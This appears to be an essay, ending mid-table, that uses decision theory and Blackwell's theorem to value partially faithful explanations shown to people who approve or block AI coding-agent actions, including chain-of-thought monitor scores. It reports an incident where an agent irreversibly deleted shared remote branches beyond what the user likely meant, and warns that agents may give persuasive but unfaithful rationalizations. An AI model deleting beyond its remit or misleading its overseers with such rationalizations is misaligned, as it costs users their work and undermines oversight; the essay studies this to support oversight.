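# How Much a Partially Faithful Explanation Is Worth to a Human Overseer

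## The decision to approve or block, and what an explanation is

Human oversight of an AI system means that people watch what the system does and step in when it is about to cause harm. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate activity in which somebody has the job of monitoring the system and intervening when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. One common form is the approval step, where the system proposes an action and waits for a person, the overseer, to approve or block it. The overseer often also sees some account of the reasons behind the proposal.

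That account may contain only some of the real reasons, or none of them. Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, has two tools for assessing how much such an account is worth to the overseer. The value of information is the gain in expected payoff from seeing something before deciding. The Blackwell order ranks sources of information by whether one is at least as good as another for every possible decision. The value of information depends on the options and payoffs of the particular decision, so calculating it requires stating precisely what the overseer is deciding.

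### A command that waits for approval

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can stop before running a command and show a permission prompt with a short description, the command itself, and a question asking whether to proceed. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, the description is "Run the test suite" and the command is `npm test`, which runs a project's automated tests. The user can answer no, yes, or a broader yes that also covers later commands.

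The decision to approve or block a test run has minor consequences. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a more serious case, adapted from the company's internal log of incidents. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a project's code, some on the user's own machine and some on a server that a team may share. The agent listed the branches on the server, selected those that matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. The deletion could not be undone, and the user may have meant only the local branches.

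Suppose this command had paused for the overseer's approval, with the description "Delete old branches that nobody needs" (the incident is real, but the description is invented). The overseer would read the same description whether the agent had checked that nobody needed the branches or had only matched their names. In the first case, approving would be sensible. In the second, the stated reason would have played no part in the agent's selection, and approving could lose a colleague a week's work.

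In 2026, several widely used coding agents needed approval for some actions, though the actions differed between agents. OpenAI's Codex edits files and runs commands freely inside the folder it is working in, but it must ask before it edits files elsewhere or uses the network. By default, those requests go to the user, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Microsoft's code editor, Visual Studio Code, runs common read-only commands automatically but asks for confirmation before running risky ones, such as the file-deleting command `rm`, according to *Manage approvals and permissions*. GitHub's command-line agent needs explicit approval before it runs destructive commands, edits files or opens web addresses.

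Some of this work is moving from people to software. In August 2026 Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that an automated check would review actions by default on several of its plans. Users had been approving 97% of the prompts. By November the check was the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and in Visual Studio Code on every plan. Anthropic still has users approve the plans that its agent writes in a separate planning mode, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

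Gaube and colleagues discuss oversight outside coding, in hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. They also cite Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. A radiologist who accepts or overrides an automated reading of a brain scan makes the same kind of decision as the programmer.

### Explanations, and how faithful they are

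From here on, an explanation means any account of why a system proposes an action. The one-line description in a permission prompt is about the briefest example. Another is the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is the text a language model writes while working towards an answer. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) includes other kinds: rules, comparable past cases, scores for how much each part of the input mattered, simpler models that imitate the original, and summaries of a model's internal computations.

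An explanation is faithful if it reflects the reasons that produced the system's output, and plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often confuse the two, and that this is dangerous. They illustrate the difference with a system that has an added component for writing explanations, trained on explanations written by people. The training rewards text that resembles what a person would write, whether or not it reflects how the system reached its decision.

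Coding agents raise the same worry. Anthropic warns that an agent could produce persuasive rationalizations for a dangerous command, such as that the user had implicitly approved it earlier. A busy overseer might well accept that. Jacovi and Goldberg use the example of a judge reading a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge takes it for the model's actual reasoning.

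Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot tell by reading an explanation whether it is faithful, since a person who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Readers' ratings of explanations therefore measure plausibility. Some of the faithfulness tests they survey change the model's input. For example, if an explanation highlights certain words as decisive, the tester erases those words and checks whether the output changes. An overseer deciding whether to approve or block an action has no time for such a test and has to rely on what others have found about explanations of that kind.

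Faithfulness is also separate from whether the action is correct. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that it should be possible to explain a model's wrong predictions just as well as its right ones. In the branch case, a faithful explanation might be "these names match the pattern `old-*`; no check on who uses them". Deleting the branches would still be a bad idea, and the explanation would be valuable because it gives the overseer grounds to block the deletion. Conversely, the branches may really be unused, so that deleting them does no harm, while the stated reason is made up.

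Jacovi and Goldberg think it is unproductive to treat faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation approximates the process it describes, so it loses information, and for some inputs it will deviate from what the model did. A critic who looks for a counterexample will nearly always find one. Jacovi and Goldberg call instead for a graded notion of faithfulness, though they leave the exact measure open. They suggest that a method of explanation could be faithful enough for some models and tasks but not others, or faithful on some inputs but not others.

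An explanation is partially faithful if it is faithful only sometimes or only in part. The second sense is more useful to an overseer because they decide on one action at a time. They want to know how likely this explanation is to leave out what matters.

### Payoffs and the 10% rule

To put a price on an explanation, the decision needs numbers. Guo and colleagues list what has to be specified: the actions open to the decision-maker, the possible states of the world, a payoff for each combination of action and state, and the probability of each state before any further information arrives. Here the actions are to approve or to block. The states are that the proposed action is safe or that it is harmful. The payoffs, which stay the same throughout, are these:

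| | Action is safe | Action is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | +1 | −9 |
| Block | 0 | 0 |

Approving a safe action gets some work done and is worth +1, while approving a harmful action is worth −9. Blocking an action changes nothing and is worth 0, so an overseer who blocks a safe action gives up the +1.

The expected payoff of a choice is the average result it would bring over many cases like this one: each possible payoff, multiplied by its probability, and then summed. Write *p* for the probability that the action is harmful. Approving then has an expected payoff of

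(1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × (−9) = 1 − 10*p*.

Blocking always yields 0, so approving is at least as good as blocking when 1 − 10*p* is zero or more. The overseer therefore approves if the chance of harm is at most 10%. At exactly 10% the two choices are equally good, and the overseer approves by convention.

The 10% threshold depends only on the ratio of the payoffs. It equals the gain from a safe approval divided by the sum of that gain and the loss from a harmful one, here 1/(1 + 9). If the loss were 99 instead of 9, the overseer should approve only when the chance of harm was 1% or less, which might be more realistic for deleting a team's shared work. The example uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy.

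In an example from Guo and colleagues, a physician faces the same kind of decision about whether to perform a biopsy. Performing it scores 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it is absent, while not performing it scores a fixed amount between 0 and 1. The expected score of the biopsy equals the probability of disease, so the physician should perform it once that probability exceeds the fixed amount. In both problems, information can matter only by moving a probability across a threshold.

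Real approval prompts offer a few more options than this. A Claude Code user who answers no can attach a comment giving the reason, and the agent continues with that information. An overseer can also check before answering. The example leaves these options out for now.

### Two queues

The prior is the chance of harm that an overseer assigns to an action before reading its explanation. A sensible prior comes from the track record. For example, if one in twenty similar actions has turned out harmful, the prior is 5%. The running example is two queues of proposed actions that differ only in their priors.

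| | Share harmful | Approve everything | Block everything | Best default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky queue | 20% | −1.00 per action | 0 | Block |
| Routine queue | 5% | +0.50 per action | 0 | Approve |

The figures follow from 1 − 10*p*. In the risky queue, approving everything gives 1 − 2 = −1, so an overseer who knows nothing more should block every action, which gives 0. In the routine queue, approving everything gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.50, so the overseer should approve every action, even though one in twenty does damage. An explanation is worth something only if it helps the overseer do better than 0 in the risky queue or 0.50 in the routine queue.

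Both queues have rough counterparts in practice. An overseer who sees every file edit and shell command has something like the routine queue, where most items are harmless. A riskier queue can arise when software filters the requests first. Microsoft offers a setting in which a language model judges each proposed step and passes on to the user only those it does not approve. The 20% and the 5% are illustrative, and possibly high for everyday coding. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that an automated reviewer denied 7 of 720 requests, or about 1%, in a snapshot of OpenAI's internal use.

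### The disclosure rate and Bayes' rule

We assume each explanation is either a flag, which shows a reason to block, or clean, which shows none. The admission that the agent checked nothing but names is a flag. We measure how faithful the explanations are by the disclosure rate, φ (phi), which is the share of harmful actions whose explanation is a flag. It ranges from 0, where both safe and harmful actions come with clean explanations, to 1, where every harmful action comes with a flag.

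The example also assumes no false alarms, meaning that the explanation of a safe action is always clean. A flag therefore proves that the action is harmful, and the overseer is uncertain only when the explanation is clean.

This deliberately simplifies partial faithfulness. It ignores explanations that hint at a problem without stating it, and unfaithful explanations of safe actions, which do no damage here. It also assumes that a faithful explanation of a harmful action would reveal the harm, which may not be true if the agent was mistaken about what the command would do. The simplification reduces the overseer's problem to a single number, close in spirit to the input-by-input grading that Jacovi and Goldberg propose.

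With a prior and a disclosure rate, the overseer can work out the chance of harm after a clean explanation using Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Of 100 actions from the risky queue, 20 are harmful. At a disclosure rate of one half, ten of those raise a flag and ten come with a clean explanation. The 80 safe actions all have clean explanations too. Ten of the 90 clean explanations therefore belong to harmful actions, so the chance of harm after a clean explanation is 10/90, or about 11%.

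As a formula, with *p* for the prior,

chance of harm after a clean explanation = *p*(1 − φ) / (1 − *p*φ).

The numerator is the share of all actions that are harmful and unflagged, and the denominator is the share of all actions with a clean explanation. In the routine queue, at the same disclosure rate, a clean explanation lowers the chance of harm from 5% to about 2.6%.

So a clean explanation cuts the chance of harm nearly in half in both queues. In the risky queue, however, the remaining chance is 11%, which is still above the 10% line. An overseer who reads the explanation correctly, and knows that half of all harmful actions go unflagged, should keep blocking in that queue even when the explanation is clean.

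## The value of an explanation that is read correctly, and how two explanations compare

If explanations disclose only half of all harmful actions, an overseer of the risky queue blocks every action, whether or not its explanation discloses harm. The overseer would do the same without reading anything, so the explanations are worth nothing to them.

In a 1966 paper, the engineer Ronald Howard valued information this way, by how much it improves a particular decision. The statistician David Blackwell had already compared sources of information for all decisions at once in papers from 1951 and 1953. Howard's calculation suits a single overseer with known payoffs, but a company designing one permission prompt for thousands of users needs Blackwell's comparison as well.

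### The value of information

A signal is anything a person observes before deciding whose probabilities depend on the true state of the world. In the running example, the explanation is a signal with two possible readings, flag and clean. Liang, in the lecture notes *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, has the decision-maker choose a strategy, which is a rule that assigns an action to each reading. The value of the signal is the expected payoff of the best strategy minus the expected payoff of the best fixed action:

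V = E[ maxₐ E(*u* | *s*) ] − maxₐ E(*u*).

Here *u* is the payoff, *a* is the action and *s* is the reading. The inner maximum is the best the overseer can do after a given reading, and the outer E averages that over the readings, weighted by how often each occurs. The last term is the payoff of the best default, which is 0 in the risky queue and 0.50 in the routine queue.

With two actions and two readings, the overseer has four strategies: approve everything, block everything, approve on a clean explanation and block on a flag, or do the reverse. The first two ignore the explanation, and the overseer can still use them after reading it. The best of the four can't do worse than the better of those two, so the explanation's value is never negative.

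*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) makes the same argument about AI advice in general. It defines the value of a signal as how much it would help a person who used it optimally, and warns that people may misinterpret the advice or give it the wrong weight. The argument also assumes that using the signal takes no time or effort, though a long reasoning trace takes time to read. It further assumes that the overseer knows how faithful the explanations are. A later section shows that someone who overestimates the disclosure rate can do worse with an explanation than without one.

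### The break-even disclosure rate

In the risky queue, the only strategy that can beat blocking everything is to approve on a clean explanation and block on a flag. It earns +1 on every safe action, and 80% of the actions are safe. It loses 9 on every harmful action with a clean explanation, and these make up a share 0.2(1 − φ) of the queue. The expected payoff per action is therefore

0.8 − 1.8(1 − φ).

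At φ = 0 this equals −1, the same as approving everything, because every explanation is clean. It reaches 0 at φ = 5/9 (about 56%). Below that rate the overseer should keep blocking, and the explanation is worth nothing. Above it the value rises linearly to 0.80 at φ = 1, the payoff from approving every safe action and blocking every harmful one.

The same steps give the break-even rate for any prior *p* and any loss *L*, with the gain from a safe approval still set at 1. Approving on clean explanations pays

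(1 − *p*) − *pL*(1 − φ).

This is zero or more when 1 − φ is at most (1 − *p*)/(*pL*), so the break-even disclosure rate is

φ* = 1 − (1 − *p*)/(*pL*).

The overseer can tolerate letting through at most a fraction (1 − *p*)/(*pL*) of harmful actions. In the risky queue, this is 0.8/1.8, or four in nine.

In the routine queue the formula gives a negative φ*, so approving on clean explanations beats blocking at any disclosure rate, as expected when the overseer approves by default. Following the explanations yields 0.95 − 0.45(1 − φ), or 0.50 + 0.45φ. Subtracting the default payoff of 0.50 leaves a value of 0.45φ. Any disclosure helps, because each flag prevents a loss of 9 on an action the overseer would otherwise have approved.

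| Disclosure rate φ | Chance of harm after a clean explanation, risky queue | Value, risky queue | Value, routine queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 15.8% | 0 | 0.113 |
| 50% | 11.1% | 0 | 0.225 |
| 55.6% | 10% | 0 | 0.250 |
| 75% | 5.9% | 0.350 | 0.338 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.800 | 0.450 |

Raising the disclosure rate from 0 to 50% would be worth 0.225 per action in the routine queue and nothing in the risky one. Raising it from 50% to 100% would again be worth 0.225 in the routine queue, but 0.80 in the risky queue. Past the break-even point, each extra percentage point of disclosure is worth four times as much in the risky queue as in the routine one, because harmful actions are four times as common there.

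The break-even rate also depends heavily on the size of the loss.

| | Loss of 2 | Loss of 9 | Loss of 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky queue (20% harmful) | any disclosure helps | 56% | 96% |
| Routine queue (5% harmful) | any disclosure helps | any disclosure helps | 81% |

With a loss of 99, even the routine queue is too dangerous to approve by default, and explanations have to disclose more than 81% of harmful actions to be worth anything. So the same explanations could be useful for ordinary file edits but useless for irreversible deletions, even if the share of harmful actions is the same.

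### Why some faithfulness can be worth nothing

In the risky queue, the explanation's value stays flat until the disclosure rate reaches 5/9, then rises. De Lara and Gossner (2019) explain such flat stretches in general terms in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*. They define the confidence set as the set of beliefs at which the choices that were best before the information arrived are still best. They prove that information has positive value exactly when it has some chance of moving the person's belief outside this set.

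In the risky queue the default is to block, so the confidence set contains every chance of harm from 10% upward. A half-disclosing explanation moves the overseer's belief to 100% after a flag or 11% after a clean explanation, and both are in the set. In the routine queue the set runs from 0 to 10%. A clean explanation keeps the belief in that set, but a flag moves it to 100%, which is outside.

An explanation therefore helps in the routine queue only when it flags an action, since the overseer would otherwise approve. In the risky queue the overseer would block by default, so an explanation helps only when it is clean. Even then, approval is justified only if few of the actions with clean explanations are harmful.

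An exercise in Liang's notes shows that even good information can be worthless. A decision-maker must say which of two equally likely states is true and earns 1 for a correct answer. A signal matches the true state 75% of the time, so following it earns 0.75 on average. A second, independent signal with the same accuracy doesn't raise that average. If it agrees with the first, the decision-maker gives the same answer with more confidence. If it disagrees, the two states are equally likely again, so there is no reason to switch.

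Two explanations that are each worth nothing alone can also be worth something together. Suppose an overseer of the risky queue gets two explanations of each action, perhaps from different tools, and each discloses half of the harmful actions. Either one alone is worth 0. If they miss harms independently of each other, a quarter of harmful actions escape both, so together they disclose 75% and are worth 0.35. If they miss the same harms, the pair is still worth 0.

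An explanation's value also depends on how close the overseer's prior is to 10%, the point where the overseer is indifferent between approving and blocking. A half-disclosing explanation is worth 0.225 at a prior of 5% and 0.45 at a prior of 10%. Its value falls at higher priors, reaching zero at about 18%. De Lara and Gossner find more generally that information is most valuable to people who are undecided.

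They also work through an example in which a property owner decides whether to insure and for how much. The owner is about to receive news that will move the estimated chance of a loss slightly up or down. If the owner thinks a loss is too unlikely to be worth insuring against, the news is worthless, because even bad news would not lead to a purchase. If the owner is exactly undecided, the value of the news is proportional to the size of the change in the estimate. If the owner already has cover, the news allows a small adjustment to the amount, and its value is positive but very small because it is proportional to the square of the change.

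An overseer who can only approve or block cannot adjust their response by degrees. An intermediate option, such as letting the agent delete one branch and checking the result, might make some less faithful explanations useful.

### Garbling and Blackwell's theorem

So far, the value of an explanation has depended on the overseer's prior and payoffs. The Blackwell order compares explanations across every decision problem, whatever the actions, payoffs and prior. Checking every problem individually is impossible, but Blackwell found an equivalent test that doesn't involve decisions.

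The test uses garbling. A garbling is a signal that somebody could make from another signal by adding noise or dropping detail, without looking at the true state again. Suppose explanations have a disclosure rate of 80%. Before the overseer sees them, a program that has no access to the actions keeps each flag with probability 5/8 and otherwise replaces it with a clean explanation. Harmful actions now come with a flag 0.8 × 5/8 = 50% of the time, and safe actions still never do, so the result is equivalent to an explanation with a disclosure rate of 50%.

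The same procedure turns any disclosure rate φ₁ into any lower rate φ₂ by keeping each flag with probability *r* = φ₂/φ₁. Economists usually write this procedure as a matrix product. In the first and last matrices below, the rows are the states, the columns are the readings "clean" and "flag", and each entry is the probability of that reading in that state. The middle matrix is the noise.

```
safe      [ 1         0  ]     [ 1        0 ]     [ 1         0  ]
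harmful   [ 1 - φ₁    φ₁ ]  ×  [ 1 - r    r ]  =  [ 1 - φ₂    φ₂ ]
```

Cheng and Kim (2026), in *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures*, call this kind of step a signal replacement. It swaps one reading for another at the same rate in every state. They show that a continuous path of such replacements connects any signal to any signal below it in the Blackwell order.

Blackwell's theorem is that the following statements about two signals, X and Y, are equivalent, so that if one holds they all do:

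- X is at least as valuable as Y in every decision problem.
- Y is a garbling of X.
- Any pattern of behavior that is possible with Y is also possible with X. A pattern of behavior here means the probability of taking each action in each state.
- For any prior, the beliefs that X leads to are a mean-preserving spread of those that Y leads to. They have the same average but are more spread out.

Liang's notes add a fifth version, in terms of convex functions. *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) emphasizes the first two versions, one about how useful information is and the other about the technology that produces it. It also works out which other rankings of signals can be described in two similar ways.

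The disclosure rates of 50% and 80% illustrate the statement about beliefs. In the risky queue, a 50% rate leaves the overseer's belief at 11% in 90 cases out of 100 and at 100% in the other 10. An 80% rate leaves it at about 5% in 84 cases and at 100% in the other 16. The average is 20% at both rates, because beliefs formed by Bayes' rule average out to the prior, but the higher rate puts more beliefs near 0% or 100%.

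One half of the proof is short. If Y is a garbling of X, an overseer who has X can add the noise themselves and then follow whatever strategy they would have used with Y, so X is worth at least as much as Y.

For the other half, suppose that Y is not a garbling of X. Then one pattern of behavior, announcing Y's reading, is possible with Y but not with X, because anyone who could reproduce that reading from X would have garbled X into Y. The patterns that are possible with X form a convex set, since the overseer can toss a coin to choose between two strategies. A flat surface separates a closed convex set from any point outside it. Liang's proof, which builds on work by Henrique de Oliveira, treats the coefficients of that surface as payoffs. A decision-maker with those payoffs does strictly better with Y than with X, so it is false that X is at least as good as Y in every decision problem.

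In the running example, the theorem means that raising the disclosure rate never hurts an overseer who reads explanations correctly, whatever the prior and the loss, as long as there are still no false alarms. The table of values shows that raising the rate does not always help, either. Guo and colleagues apply the theorem to explanations computed from what the overseer already sees, which the next section covers.

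Noise can also come from not knowing which explanations to trust. Suppose half of all explanations disclose every harm and the other half disclose none, and this split doesn't depend on whether the action is safe. Immorlica, Lucier and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* that a reader who can't tell the sources apart is in the same position as someone reading the average signal, which here has a disclosure rate of 50%. In the risky queue, that signal is worth 0. An overseer who can tell the sources apart would follow the fully disclosing explanations, which are worth 0.80, and block the actions that come with the others, for an average of 0.40. Knowing the source can never make an overseer do worse, because the overseer can always ignore it.

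Knowing the source adds nothing in the routine queue, because the value there is proportional to the disclosure rate. The value is 0.225 with or without that knowledge, since half of 0.45 equals the value at a rate of one half. A label marking which explanations are trustworthy would therefore help most where the overseer blocks by default.

Immorlica and colleagues also find that more data can make up for not knowing the source. If the average signal is right 75% of the time in each of two states, and the number of signals is large, a reader who doesn't know the sources needs at most about eight times as many signals to do as well as one who does. This helps little when an overseer gets only one explanation per action.

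### Detections against false alarms

The disclosure rate alone can rank explanations because the example has so far ruled out false alarms. In practice, an agent's reasoning trace might contain a warning about a safe deletion. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe actions whose explanation raises a flag. When this rate is above zero, a flag no longer proves that the action is harmful, and an explanation with a higher disclosure rate may also produce more false alarms.

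With only two states, a graph can show everything that a signal makes possible. Each strategy blocks some share *d* of the harmful actions (the detections) and some share *f* of the safe ones (the false alarms). The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows, for each *f*, the largest *d* that any strategy can reach without its share of false alarms exceeding *f* (*Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments*, 2009).

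Goela and Raginsky (2018), in *Channel Polarization through the Lens of Blackwell Measures*, study communication channels that carry one of two symbols, which are mathematically the same as signals about two states. They state that one signal ranks at or above another in Blackwell's order exactly when the combinations of detection and false-alarm rates it makes possible include all those the other makes possible, which means that its curve on the graph lies nowhere below the other's.

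For approve-or-block decisions it is easy to see why a higher curve is better. The expected payoff of any strategy is

(1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) − *pL*(1 − *d*),

so a signal affects the payoff only through *d* and *f*. If one curve is at least as high everywhere, the overseer can match or beat every point on the lower curve, whatever *p* and *L* are.

But two curves can cross. Suppose a developer is choosing between two methods of producing explanations. Method A flags 60% of harmful actions and no safe ones. Method B flags 90% of harmful actions, but also 20% of safe ones.

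| | Payoff of best default | Payoff with A | Payoff with B | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky queue, loss of 9 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.46 | B |
| Risky queue, loss of 2 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.60 | A |
| Routine queue, loss of 9 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.72 | A |

For the risky queue with a loss of 9, A yields 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.4 × 9 = 0.08. With B, the overseer loses a fifth of the gains from safe actions, leaving 0.64, but approves only a tenth of the harmful ones, which subtracts 0.18 and leaves 0.46. If the loss is 2 instead, the overseer's default becomes approving everything, which yields 0.40, and A is better than B, at 0.64 to 0.60.

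The ranking reverses in the routine queue, even though the payoffs are the same. That queue has so few harmful actions that B's false alarms add more loss than its extra detections prevent. A person who reviews both queues should therefore want B's explanations in the risky queue and A's in the routine one.

Switching from A to B raises detections by 30 percentage points and false alarms by 20. The switch is worth making if 0.3*pL* is greater than 0.2(1 − *p*), which requires a loss above about 2.7 at 20% harm and above about 12.7 at 5% harm.

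On the graph, A's curve starts at a detection rate of 60% with no false alarms. To catch more harmful actions, the overseer has to block some actions with clean explanations at random. Blocking a fifth of them gives 20% false alarms and 68% detections, compared with B's 90% detections at the same false alarm rate. With B, the overseer can reduce false alarms by ignoring some flags at random, but eliminating them all requires ignoring every flag, which leaves no detections. The curves cross at about 15% false alarms and 66% detections, so neither method is a garbling of the other, and Blackwell's order does not rank them.

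### Why a single score cannot rank every pair

A score ranks every pair of explanations, including pairs like A and B. One such score is accuracy, the share of actions on which the overseer decides correctly. If the overseer of the risky queue blocks flagged actions and approves the rest, accuracy is 92% with A and 82% with B, but at a loss of 9, B is worth almost six times as much as A.

Chambers, Masatlioglu and colleagues (2026) prove a general result of this kind in *Measuring Choice Difficulty*. A source of information can make people more confident that they have chosen correctly and still lower their expected payoff. This happens because accuracy and confidence depend only on which option is better, while the payoff also depends on how much better it is. This conflict disappears in experiments that pay the same for every correct answer. The payoffs for approving and blocking are unequal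 here, because a missed harm counts nine times as much as a needless block.

Researchers who test whether a model's reasoning trace reveals what influenced its answers often report a score called g-mean². *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) uses it in experiments that add a cue to a question. A monitor reads only the trace and judges whether the cue influenced the answer. The score is the monitor's detection rate multiplied by the geometric mean (the square root of the product) of two other rates: how often it correctly reports no influence when there was no cue, and how often it does so when there was a cue but the model didn't give the cued answer. Using the geometric mean prevents a monitor from scoring well by doing well on only the easier of these two cases.

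If both of those rates equal one minus the false-alarm rate, A scores 0.60 × 1 = 0.60 and B scores 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72. The score ranks B above A whatever the stakes, which is wrong for two of the three overseers in the table.

In this simplified form, the score can also rise when explanations become less informative. This violates what Cheng and Kim consider the most basic requirement of any measure of information, that a more informative signal never gets a lower score. Explanations that flag every harmful action and 90% of safe ones score 1 × 0.10 = 0.10. Deleting half of the flags at random only adds noise, but it lowers the detection rate to 50% and the false-alarm rate to 45%, which raises the score to 0.50 × 0.55 = 0.275.

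The choice of score can also change how large an effect appears. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) compares implicit and explicit nudges to a model, and reports both the detection rate and a combined score, g-mean². In three settings, the detection rate was 46, 11 and 42 percentage points higher for explicit nudges, and g-mean² was 0.33, 0.01 and 0.34 higher. In the second setting, g-mean² therefore shows almost no effect, despite the 11-point difference in detection rate.

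Another common score, resolution, ranks A above B, the reverse of g-mean². Resolution measures how far a set of well-calibrated probabilities spreads out around the base rate, and in the risky queue it is about 0.087 for A and 0.056 for B. Each ranking is right for only some overseers. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), a study in which 300 novices judged whether images showed cancerous blood cells, points out that two sets of judgments with the same resolution can support opposite decisions at different thresholds for intervening. The study therefore used Blackwell's criterion alongside resolution to test whether people's judgments had become more informative.

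Blackwell's order is strict because it covers every conceivable decision, including strange ones that no overseer will face. Economists have a less demanding alternative, the Lehmann order, which considers only decisions where higher actions suit higher states and can therefore rank pairs that Blackwell's order can't. But Cheng and Kim note that the two orders coincide when there are only two states, so the Lehmann order doesn't help when actions are either safe or harmful. The disagreement over A and B also doesn't depend on strange decisions, since changing the share of harmful actions or the size of the loss is enough to produce it.

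No single faithfulness score can rank explanations correctly for every overseer, because combining the detection rate and the false-alarm rate into one number fixes how much a missed harm counts relative to a false alarm. If researchers publish the two rates separately, overseers can use their own prior and loss to work out which explanations to prefer.

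## What an explanation adds when the overseer can already see the case

Detection and false-alarm rates describe an explanation on its own, but an overseer usually sees more than the explanation. In the branch example, the prompt also shows the command, and the overseer could look up who last used each branch. Guo and colleagues prove that many explanations add nothing for a reader who makes perfect use of everything else on the screen.

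### Why an explanation can be redundant

In their framework, a reader may see the case itself, the system's recommendation, and an explanation. A fixed procedure produces the explanation from only the case and the recommendation. For example, it might take the text of a review and the label a classifier gave it, and highlight the words that counted most towards the label.

The proof compares a reader who has the case and the recommendation with a second reader who also has the explanation. The first reader could run the procedure to produce the explanation without any further observation of the true state. The second reader's information is therefore a garbling of the first's, and by Blackwell's theorem it is worth no more in any decision. It is also worth no less, because the second reader could ignore the explanation, so the two readers' information has the same value.

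By the same reasoning, a reader who sees all of the model's inputs gains nothing from the recommendation, because the model computed it from those inputs. Guo and colleagues conclude that anyone who offers such an explanation assumes that the reader is not fully rational. A fully rational reader, in their sense, knows how often each kind of case turns out well or badly and can calculate anything without effort, so they would learn no more from a maze with the solution drawn in than from the bare maze.

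Suppose each request in the risky queue comes with a log of who last used the affected files. An ideal reader of the log would spot 75% of the harmful actions and raise no false alarms. A program computes an explanation from the log and flags 60% of the harmful actions. With a loss of 9, the explanation alone is worth 0.08 per action and the log alone is worth 0.35. The two together are still worth 0.35, because an ideal reader of the log already spots every harmful action the program flags.

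### When an explanation does add information

The result doesn't apply if the explanation draws on something the overseer can't see. An agent may have read forty files before proposing a command, while the prompt shows only the command. A summary of those files could then give even an ideal reader new information. A reasoning trace could too, if it showed that the agent matched the branch names and never checked for recent use.

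Guo and colleagues treat summaries of a model's internal computations as determined by the input and the output. That is reasonable if the reader knows exactly which model is running. But a reader who is unsure how the model was trained may learn something from its internal states that they couldn't learn from the input.

A language model may word its rationale differently each time, but this variation adds no useful information if it is unrelated to whether the action is safe. If a second model writes the description in a permission prompt using only the command on the screen, the description is redundant for an ideal reader, however well written it is.

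### Why people may benefit anyway

People often leave much of the available information unused. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed an experiment in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were fake, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. People's initial judgments contained about 15% of the useful information available, and the AI's estimates about 65%. After people saw those estimates, their judgments contained only about 30%.

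Guo, Ustun and Hullman describe how a redundant explanation could help such readers. An overseer who skims a long log gets only a rough idea of it, and may find it easier to learn what a flag means than what the log means. Other readers have the right beliefs but choose erratically, perhaps because they are short of time. They might judge whether the recommendation is right by how well the highlighted words match the ones they would have picked.

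A reader who knows nothing about how cases or recommendations relate to the truth can use neither route. That reader needs an explanation that gives direct information about the truth, such as the probability that the recommendation is correct.

### Three values of an explanation

Guo, Ustun and Hullman define three quantities, which an example with numbers can illustrate. In the risky queue, suppose a hurried overseer reading the log spots 60% of the harmful actions, and the program's flags raise this to 65%. The overseer and the program miss somewhat different harmful actions, so between them they catch 70%. As before, there are no false alarms.

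| Who decides, and with what | Harmful actions caught | Payoff per action |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal reader with only the prior, who blocks everything | all | 0 |
| Hurried overseer with the log | 60% | 0.08 |
| Hurried overseer with the log and the explanation | 65% | 0.17 |
| Ideal reader who sees the hurried overseer's decisions and the explanation | 70% | 0.26 |
| Ideal reader with the log | 75% | 0.35 |

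The *theoretic value* is how much an ideal reader gains from seeing the case rather than relying on the prior alone, which here is 0.35. It is the same for every explanation of that case, and a low value means that no explanation of this kind can help much. Of the 0.35, the explanation contains 0.08 by itself, and the reader has to get the other 0.27 from the case.

To estimate the theoretic value, researchers need cases whose true answers they know. Each text or image is unique, so a naive calculation would let the ideal reader memorize all the answers. Guo, Ustun and Hullman therefore sort similar cases into groups, learn the frequencies from one part of the data, and require the ideal reader to score nearly as well on the rest. The resulting score depends on the grouping, and people who read the original text could in principle exceed it.

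The *human-complementary value* is the part of the available gain that people don't already capture without the explanation. To measure it, researchers collect people's unaided decisions and calculate the payoff an ideal reader could get from those decisions alone. They subtract this from the ideal reader's payoff with the case. In the example, this leaves 0.35 − 0.08 = 0.27. Combining the explanation with the overseer's decisions would capture 0.18 of that, and the other 0.09 is available only from the log.

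The *behavioral value* is how much showing the explanation changes people's actual payoffs, here 0.17 − 0.08 = 0.09. It can be negative. Researchers estimate it by randomly assigning people to see the explanation or not, often with a statistical model that adjusts for trial order and differences between people.

People's demand for explanations is a poor guide to how much explanations add to what they already know. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) found that participants undervalued explanations even when these complemented their private information and made their decisions more accurate.

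### Two experiments reanalyzed

Guo, Ustun and Hullman estimated these values from two earlier experiments on classifying text. In both, the payoff is accuracy, so a behavioral value of 0.10 means ten percentage points more correct answers.

| Task | Explanation | Behavioral value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive hotel reviews | Heatmap | 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
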